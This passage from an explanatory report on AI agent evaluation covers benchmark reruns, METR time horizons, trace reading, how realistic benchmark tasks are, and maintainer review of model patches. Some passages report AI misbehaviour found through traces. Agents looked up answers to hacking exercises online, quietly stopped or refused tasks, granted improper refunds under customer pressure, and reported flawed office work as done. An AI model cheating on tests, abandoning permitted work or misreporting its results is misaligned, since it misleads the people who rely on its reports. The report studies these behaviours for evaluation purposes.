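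Some of the 27B team's gain came from avoiding answers that ran on too long. Working alone, Qwen3.8-27B scored 66.8% and hit its output limit in 150 of 500 attempts. In one run with a higher limit, it repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. In 35 of the 500 attempts, the model working alone produced no program. The team solved the problem in 28 of those cases, which accounts for 5.6 points of the team's 25.6-point gain. A simpler way to stop the model from running on might have recovered some of those points.

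### Running the test again

The method's name stands for "Gorilla vs. 5 Humans", and a popular version of the claim is that five small models beat a giant one, although the method doesn't fix the number of copies. *¿5 modelos de IA chicos le ganan a uno gigante programando?* (Blanco, 2026) describes how the developers of memdoor, a software project with its own version of the workflow, tried to reproduce the result. They rebuilt the original harness with the same prompts, but used only the first ten of the 100 problems, with five attempts at each.

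Memdoor's workflow solved an average of 9.8 of the ten problems, compared with 9.6 for the original workflow and 8.0 for single calls to Fable. Blanco calls the difference between 9.8 and 9.6 a technical tie. The gap to Fable is larger, but Fable's score could come from failing the same two problems every time. The result suggests that the method also works for people who did not invent it, but ten problems are too few to confirm a lead of 2 or 3 points on 100 problems. Memdoor's developers also had an interest in the outcome because they were testing their own product.

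The reproduction's 50 attempts cost $35.79 in total, an average of $0.72 each, compared with an average of $0.61 for Fable in the original study. The reproduction's headline figure is lower, a median of $0.39 per attempt, so some attempts must have cost much more than that. The comparison with the original study is rough, since the ten problems may be harder or easier than the rest. The median attempt took 40 minutes.

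Even a faithful rerun may not use exactly the same model. The memdoor developers ran their models through OpenRouter, which can send requests for one model to several hosting companies. When Gao and colleagues used OpenRouter for some of their tests, this routing was the main source of variation between runs. The hosts may use different builds of a model or store its parameters less precisely, and some cut answers short or dropped the connection. For their main results, Gao and colleagues used one fixed host for each model.

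Evaluators can test many systems under the same conditions. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) provides a common harness that runs agents and records what they do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used HAL to study 13 models on tau-bench's airline tasks, all with the same simple tool-using agent from Sierra.

A shared harness can still suit some models better than others. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that models can perform worse in open-source harnesses because of how companies train them, so the models' ranking may change in the harnesses customers use.

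Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines nine benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Version 5.0 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

| Benchmark | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task | Grading | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | 1 | Comparisons between pairs of systems | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Completion, with no credit after a guardrail violation | Yes |
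| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | A model checks a list of criteria, and all must pass | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Tests and a grading model | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | Tests | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 | Tests | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | 5 | Official grading server | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | Accuracy and rate of false answers | Yes |
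| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | A model compares the answer with the key | No |

Systems get three or five attempts at each task in most of the smaller sets, which reduces the effect of luck. A score of 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would still have a standard error of 3.5 to 6.1 points, depending on how consistent the system is from run to run. But the benchmark makes up only a tenth of the index, so this adds at most about 0.6 points of uncertainty to the overall score.

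The index varies less than most of its component scores, but it can obscure a gain on one kind of task. A combined system that gained 10 points on Terminal-Bench and nothing elsewhere would rise by only one point on the index. A reader needs the separate coding scores to check a claim about coding agents.

### Held-out tasks

A rerun on public tasks can't rule out that a model learned the answers in training. Private tasks, which make up 60% of the weight in Artificial Analysis's index, reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the evaluator has to send them to whichever company hosts the model. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tests open models only through hosts that agree not to retain its private tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

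Evaluators can also take tasks from their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work done at the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of model capabilities, so a model can rank first in a comparison and still not be good enough for the work.

### Reading the traces

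Evaluators can't tell from a score alone why an agent passed or failed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to read traces (the paper calls them logs) to find out whether a score reflects real ability and whether that ability is likely to carry over to deployment. Traces can also reveal harmful actions that aren't visible in a correct final answer.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in tau-bench's airline set by first searching for tasks that agents solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and for tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then gave two language models the instructions, the trace, the agent's submission and the official answer, but not the grade, and had them judge whether the agent should have passed. The researchers checked each question by hand.

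The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When the researchers removed all 25, the models' average pass^5 (the chance that all five runs succeed) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Most of that rise comes from dropping the faulty tasks from the average. If no agent had ever passed a faulty task five times in a row, removing the faulty half of the tasks would have doubled the average to 41.6%. The agents therefore almost never passed the faulty tasks consistently, which supports the view that the tasks were at fault. The search started from failures, so it was better suited to finding tasks that reject good work than tasks that accept bad work.

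The traces also showed a weakness that didn't appear in the scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An airline with persistent customers would probably care more about this difference than about a few points of pass^5.

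Government evaluators have used traces to find scores that were too high and scores that were too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found agents looking up the answers to hacking exercises in online blogs. Research from the UK's AI Security Institute describes the opposite problem, in which the grader counts a model as unable to do a task when it refused the task or quietly stopped working on it. METR also found a scoring bug in one of its task sets that had caused it to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

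Kirgis and colleagues defend reading traces on the grounds that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, where an unexpected shortcut may not work. They are replying to the objection that only results matter, however the agent got them. Their argument is weaker for shortcuts an employer would accept, such as the published sorting method in AutoLab.

Another objection is that language models also make mistakes when they read traces, as the shortcut detector HackDetect did. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting one kind of behavior in a finished record is easier than completing the original task, and they recommend comparing the model's labels with human ones. How accurate the labels need to be depends on the question. A search for rare disasters, such as a deleted database, should miss as few as possible, because people can check a handful of false alarms. Estimating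 how often agents cheat requires limiting both missed cases and false alarms.

Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release traces with their benchmark scores, with restricted access where the traces contain secrets. Some leaderboards, including those for SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, have started to publish traces. Even a published trace may leave out the model's private reasoning. ARC Prize could not read GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning when it tested the model.

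### Comparing with timed human work

A score of 70% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks are, so METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It isn't the time the agent spends working, which is usually several times shorter than a person's on the tasks the agent completes.

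METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task as quickly as they can, with instructions and tools similar to the agent's. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

Before the main test, METR chooses a harness for the agent and adjusts it on a small set of development tasks. METR then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Software and staff flag runs that may have exploited a weakness in the test, and several people review the flagged runs. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

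METR then fits a curve to the agent's results, which we can write as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose an agent has a four-hour horizon and β is 0.7. It would have a 33% chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task, so its 80% time horizon would be about one hour.

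A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project but have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code could probably do the same work faster, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can replace a day of that employee's work.

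Outsiders have used METR's published data to test how much its results depend on its assumptions. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

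*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes a task look easier than it is if many people failed. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

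The rate of progress was much less sensitive, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. It could still be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

### Why strong models are hard to measure

To estimate a time horizon, METR needs tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. When it introduced version 1.1 of its task suite, METR (2026) warned that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. When a suite has only a handful of very long tasks, one faulty or unusually easy task can change the estimate a lot.

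This problem had become serious by the time Claude Opus 4.6 was measured. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's estimated horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR later labeled all measurements above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

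In November 2026, METR released a new suite with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon, or the length of task that models can complete, has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

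Strong models are more likely to fail at longer tasks, but comparing them with humans on those tasks takes much more expert time. Timing three experts on each of 50 week-long tasks would take 150 weeks of work. As Faisal notes, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the exact time horizons are less reliable than the earlier ones based on timed work.

METR also added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

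The design results still show progress. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But there are only a few such tasks, and experts have to judge the work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

### Working inside the company

Outsiders can't use a public account to test claims about unreleased models or about how a company's own staff use AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on inside access to study how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to Newsroom America, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there.

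Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

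Readers therefore know how much the conclusions rest on evidence they can't see, which is more than an ordinary company announcement tells them. But METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. The evaluator also needs the company's permission to do future evaluations, which may discourage harsh findings.

Inside access could also help with ordinary benchmark claims. An evaluator could find out how many versions of a system the company tried, which runs it left out, and whether the published score was the best of several.

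### Checking a combined system

Outside evaluators can easily run combined systems, but finding out why they succeed is harder. With an open design such as GVS5H, evaluators can read the manager's plans and the workers' results. Gao and colleagues used these traces to find a problem on which the manager made things worse. It considered the efficient method that had worked in a single call, rejected it as too error-prone, and chose a slower one. A worker then introduced a bug.

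Because Fugu's routing is secret, an outside evaluator can't trace a failure to a bad plan or a weak worker in the same way. If one worker found a leaked answer online, the evaluator might see only the final result.

An outside evaluator can still determine whether Fugu beats the models a customer could use instead by running them all under equal conditions. To find out whether Fugu beats the best model in its own pool, the evaluator would also need the list of models in that pool, which Sakana has not published for Fugu Ultra 2.0.

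The result would apply only to the version tested and the date of the test. A test of the June system could be a poor guide to the current one because the pool keeps changing. An evaluator who wants to repeat a test later should keep the tasks, the harness and the full answers.

Private tasks are also harder to protect with a combined system, because one request may reach several companies. An evaluator following METR's rules would need every host of an open model in the pool to agree not to keep the data. Fugu-Ultra's users can't exclude any model from the pool, so an evaluator may be unable to test it on private tasks and still keep them private.

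## How closely benchmark tasks resemble real work

Outside evaluators can confirm that a system solves a benchmark's tasks, but a buyer also needs to know how closely those tasks resemble the buyer's own work. A benchmark may test a different kind of work, or the same kind under easier conditions. For example, it may give the agent the five documents a task requires, when an employee would have to find them among hundreds.

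### Which kinds of work benchmarks cover

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labor market. They used O*NET, a US government database that describes work in 1,016 occupations, to list 23 job families, such as management and legal work, and 41 skills. GPT-5 then matched each of 10,288 sampled benchmark tasks with the job families and skills it involves.

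| Benchmark | Job families covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval (work products from 44 occupations) | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| TheAgentCompany (jobs in a simulated software company) | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 39.1% | 29.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 17.4% | 29.3% |
| SWE-bench | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| All 43 benchmarks together | 56.5% | 85.4% |

A job family counts as covered if even one task matches it, so coverage can be high with very little testing. Coverage is more uneven when measured by the number of matching tasks. By far the largest group of tasks involves computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Management accounts for only 1.4% of matches and legal work for 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital.

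Benchmark tasks also mostly involve two skills, getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of US employment when each job's skills are weighted by importance. Few tasks involve dealing with other people, though most jobs do. Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers favor work that is easy to describe and easy to check. Software repair is easy to check because a project's own tests can grade the result.

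Wang and colleagues accept that programming skill helps in other fields, since an agent could reconcile a company's accounts by writing a script. But they point out that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to other kinds of work.

These figures are approximate. Human reviewers agreed with the matching about 90% of the time, and some tasks fit more than one category. Building a music recommendation system, for example, could count as media work or as computing. Counting by task also gives large benchmarks more weight. The sample has 860 tasks from a programming benchmark called ColBench and 220 from GDPval, but developers don't necessarily give ColBench four times as much attention.

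Some newer tests cover fields that earlier ones neglected. Agents' Last Exam has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, and the best system on the leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them. About two tasks per sub-industry is too few to measure how good an agent is in any one of them. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark covers only law, but in more depth. When Artificial Analysis launched its version of that test, Claude Fable 5 led, but it met every grading criterion on only 14.2% of tasks.

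### Unclear goals

Most benchmark tasks are tidier than the work they represent. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of paid digital work, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with practical usefulness. But they argue that, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, a high score would not mean that AI can take over a whole profession.

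Making a task fair can make it less realistic. Many of the repairs to SWE-Bench Pro, for example, added missing requirements to the instructions. At work, people leave requirements out all the time and expect a competent colleague to fill them in. A designer testing this ability has to omit something the agent can still infer from the files or from ordinary professional knowledge.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on 50 simulated tax cases. In one, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which could cost her a lot if the sale were delayed. A grader that checked only whether the agent answered her question correctly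 would have passed the response.

### Finding the right documents

Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured how much easier a task becomes when someone has already picked out the relevant files. A pharmaceutical company donated its records, which Hua and Lian rewrote to create a fictional company, PharmaCo. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on real events at the original company, such as assessing a product's shelf life. Each task belonged to a particular employee, and the agent could open any file that employee could, which meant 775 files for two of the six employees.

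For comparison, each expert also chose a smaller set of files for every task, as benchmark designers usually do. The typical set had nine files. Hua and Lian ran Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol on each task with the full files and with the smaller set, for 192 runs in all.

| | All the employee's files | Expert's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Grading criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Agent read the necessary evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
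| Criteria passed after reading the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Average tool calls per run | 34.1 | 23.2 |

Agents that found the evidence did about equally well with or without the experts' selections, so the selections seem to have helped by sparing the agents the search. The extra files did little harm by themselves. On one task, the agents did 13 points worse with the experts' files, although they found the necessary evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that would have helped the agents understand the evidence.

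Switching from one expert's files to the other's changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average. That is a third of the 19.8-point gap between the strongest and weakest agents when both had the full files. Hua and Lian conclude that a score can depend substantially on who built the environment, and want benchmark designers to report how they chose the materials.

Chance may explain much of the 6.6 points, however. Only six runs per task used each expert's files, with about nine criteria per run. If every criterion had an independent 77% chance of passing, two identical sets of files would produce pass rates about 6.5 points apart on average. The real effect of chance may be smaller, because agents probably pass some criteria every time. But the two experts chose the same files for three of the eight tasks, so any difference on those three must be due to chance.

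The evidence that agents struggle to find documents is stronger than the evidence that their pass rate drops. The 95% interval is 10.3 to 24.3 points for the drop in finding the evidence and 1.0 to 15.6 points for the drop in the pass rate. Both intervals come from only eight tasks at one company, in an industry with unusually long documents.

### Projects that last for weeks

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test in which the agent has to find the information it needs. The test has 91 tasks across four simulated business projects, each several weeks long. Specialists from companies such as Google and McKinsey wrote the tasks, in which the agent produces work such as financial models, board presentations and design mock-ups. The source material includes more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of it is contradictory. All four projects are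 private.

Artificial Analysis uses AI models from three companies as judges. They grade each piece of work against a list of pass-or-fail checks, such as whether it uses the right evidence. They also compare it with other models' work, once for quality of analysis and once for presentation. One judge handles each check or comparison. The judges see the finished work but not the sources it cites, so they can confirm that a citation is present and looks specific, but not that the source supports the claim.

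Models can rank differently on accuracy and appearance when the two are scored separately. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 passed 51% of the checks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 41.8%. But Sol rated much higher on presentation, at 1660 to Kimi K3's 1471. Someone who judged the files by appearance would probably have picked Sol, the less accurate model.

These are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

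P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, combines all three kinds of grading into one rating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781. By the formula, Sonnet 5.5, with a 30-point lead over Fable 5.2, would win about 54% of comparisons between the two.

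The leaderboard includes no human score, so a high rating shows only that a model does better than other models. The pass-or-fail checks come closer to an absolute standard. At the launch in June 2026, Fable 5 had the highest pass rate but passed every check on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Strong models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions but about 40% of those that needed five or more files, which fits the results from PharmaCo.

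Costs varied even more than scores. Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task on average, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about four cents. GLM-5.2 scored about 90 points below Claude Opus 4.8 and cost less than a quarter as much. With that gap, it would still win about 37% of their head-to-head comparisons, so it could be the better choice for someone who can accept weaker work.

AA-Briefcase simulates long projects but runs each task separately, and for later tasks every agent may receive the same standard versions of earlier work. An agent that built a faulty financial model in the first week can therefore start the second week with a sound one. This keeps the comparison fair, but it means an agent's early mistakes don't affect its later work. Agents also can't ask questions, so they have to guess what an unclear request means and note their assumptions when they submit the work.

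ORGWorld tests agents on longer stretches of work. In its simulated nine-hour days, agents' responsibilities change and they must follow the organization's rules without constant direction, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

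### Costly mistakes

On most benchmarks, an agent that gives up on a task scores zero, the same as one that deletes a customer's records, though an employer would much prefer the first. Suppose each correct piece of work saves a company $100 and each unnoticed error costs it $5,000. An agent that gets 98 of 100 jobs right and makes unnoticed errors in the other two saves $9,800 but causes $10,000 in losses, leaving the company $200 worse off than if it hadn't used the agent.

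Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Three models scored 98%. Most of the remaining failures came from misreading something on the screen. The models usually reported the work as done anyway, so it matters a great deal whether anyone notices the errors.

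A few tests do penalize harmful actions. In AutomationBench, agents carry out office processes across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. In Artificial Analysis' version, each task has objectives the agent should achieve and guardrails, which are things it must not disturb. An agent that meets nine of ten objectives scores 90%, but zero if it also breaks a guardrail. An agent that does harm still scores no lower than one that does nothing. The current version of the legal benchmark similarly gives no credit for work that contains a significant made-up claim.

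### Comparing the work with a professional's

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI work with work done by people. OpenAI built GDPval from tasks in 44 occupations and had people with experience in each occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The score is how often they judged the model's work to be at least as good. But each task comes with files that its author selected, so the agent has little searching to do.

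Artificial Analysis uses the same tasks in its own version, GDPval-AA, but compares models with one another rather than with professionals. In September 2026, it rated Fable 5.1 at 1853 and Claude Opus 5 at 1824, with overlapping margins of error (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The Remote Labor Index comes from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 real freelance projects, worth more than $140,000 in total and covering over 6,000 hours of work. One project was to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree care company. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

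The best rate was 2.5% at the launch in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1% in July. Part of the rise may come from a better harness, because the three newer models ran with more tools and a second agent that reviewed each draft. The second agent opened the files, took screenshots and sent the work back until it approved the draft or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this review improved results, but it doesn't report scores without the second agent.

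The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. Only 15.8% of Fable 5's projects succeeded, so if it had used its whole budget every time, each success would have cost about $950. The projects are worth about $580 on average. Fable 5 probably spent less than the limit on many of them, but a client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable results.

The agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a project took humans increased, contrary to the assumption behind METR's time horizons that longer tasks are harder for agents. A model may take minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours, but none of the models tested could transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

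In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and held them to the standard expected of an employee. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. In an earlier test that February, models failed every task that one Epoch researcher gave them.

| Test | Who grades | Compared with | Best published result |
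|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | AI judges | Checklists and other models' work | Sonnet 5.5, rating 1811 |
| GDPval-AA (September) | Blind comparison of pairs | Other models' work | Fable 5.1, rating 1853 |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | A paid professional's work | Fable 5, 15.8% |
| Epoch's own tasks (October) | Epoch's criteria | The standard for its staff | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 65% |

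Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on four older models. The judge accepted far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.25% accepted by people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges often can't operate the software well enough.

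### Ranking systems with simplified tasks

A buyer who only wants to choose between two systems may not need realistic tasks. If the system that does better on tidy tasks also does better on messy ones, a simplified test will identify the better system and cost much less to run. To check this, evaluators need to run the same systems on both kinds of task, with the same budget and grading, and compare the two rankings.

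In Hua and Lian's small experiment, Opus 5 came first, Grok 4.6 second and GPT-5.6 Sol third, both with the full files and with the experts' selections. This supports the argument only weakly. Three agents can finish in only six orders, so two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. Opus 5 was also so far ahead that only a large change would have cost it first place. The best agent did change on three of eight individual tasks, though each of these comparisons used little data.

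The Center for AI Safety's AI judge, a simplified grader, has the same strength. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. It could help someone choose between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but it would badly mislead a company that wanted to know how much of its freelance work either model could do.

Simplified tests can also become too easy to separate the best models, as the browser tasks and the repaired SWE-Bench Pro did. A general ranking may not hold for a particular kind of work. When AA-Briefcase launched, Google's models did worse on it than their overall position in Artificial Analysis's index suggested.

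The size of a lead is less stable than the order. Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points when the agents received the full files and by 7.7 when they received only the files experts had selected, because Grok gained more from not having to search. Changing only the files narrowed the gap by 6.5 points, which is more than Fugu-Ultra's lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Messier conditions could widen, narrow or reverse Fugu-Ultra's lead. To find out, an evaluator would have to give both systems the same jobs with all the files an employee would have.

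## What happens to the gains in actual use

When an agent does better on realistic tasks, an organization benefits only if the agent's work passes the available tests and someone responsible for the result accepts it. The accepted work also has to save people more time than they spend instructing the agent and checking its work, and the organization has to use the saved time to finish more work.

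A gain can shrink or grow at each step. Suppose an agent attempts 100 software repairs a month. A programmer spends 20 minutes reviewing each patch that passes the tests, and each accepted patch saves two hours of programming. The table compares an old agent with three possible replacements.

| Agent | Patches that pass the tests | Patches accepted | Hours saved, minus review | Change in hours saved |
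|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40.0 | |
| New agent, equally good code | 70 | 35 (50%) | 46.7 | +17% |
| New agent, better code | 70 | 42 (60%) | 60.7 | +52% |
| New agent, worse code | 70 | 28 (40%) | 32.7 | −18% |

All three replacements score ten points higher than the old agent on the tests, but one of them saves less time than the old agent did. Even the best of the three might not raise the organization's output. If a security team has to approve every change and can handle only 30 a month, the extra 12 patches wait in a queue.

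The way developers train models is one reason to expect gains to shrink after the first step. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. For example, it is much easier to train a model directly on passing tests than on writing code that a colleague will still understand next year.

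### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

The best evidence on acceptance comes from maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. METR (2026) paid four of them to review 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. They maintain Sphinx, the testing tool pytest and the machine learning library scikit-learn, which together supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Working in GitHub as usual, they decided whether to merge each patch into the project or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

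They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. Some of the rejections must therefore reflect differences of opinion or changing standards. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have merged patches for only about 21%. The gap is 34.9 points, or 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) after adjusting for the maintainers' disagreement over human work. METR concludes that even with this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

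The human baseline is uncertain. The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches, so its standard error is about 7 points, which METR does not include in its intervals. The adjusted gap would still be large, at roughly 21 points if the true figure were 61% and 28 points if it were 75%. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 tasks and found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

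Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. In an earlier study, METR (2025) judged patches by hand and also looked for missing tests and documentation. The maintainers in the 2026 study were told to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' patches easier to accept. The fixes were also much smaller. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

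The comparison puts agents at an important disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

Some of the rejected patches needed more than a small correction. METR also counted the patches that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that threshold, but the models' adjusted scores by this measure were still only about half their test scores.

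The review conditions were also somewhat artificial, since the maintainers could not run their projects' automatic checks and may have recognized some of the human patches. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, so the gap may be a different size for current models.

The study is still useful for comparing gains on tests with gains at review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet maintainers would have merged only slightly more of Opus 4's work. Many patches that would have failed the tests with the older model passed them with Opus 4 but failed on code quality instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its code was better, so the improvement was probably larger than the test scores suggested.

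METR found weaker evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance is widening. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. For models that led the field at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which does not show a trend.

### Success on tasks that OpenAI's staff delegate

The maintainers reviewed old repairs that nobody was waiting for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) studies the work that the company's own researchers hand to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

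| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

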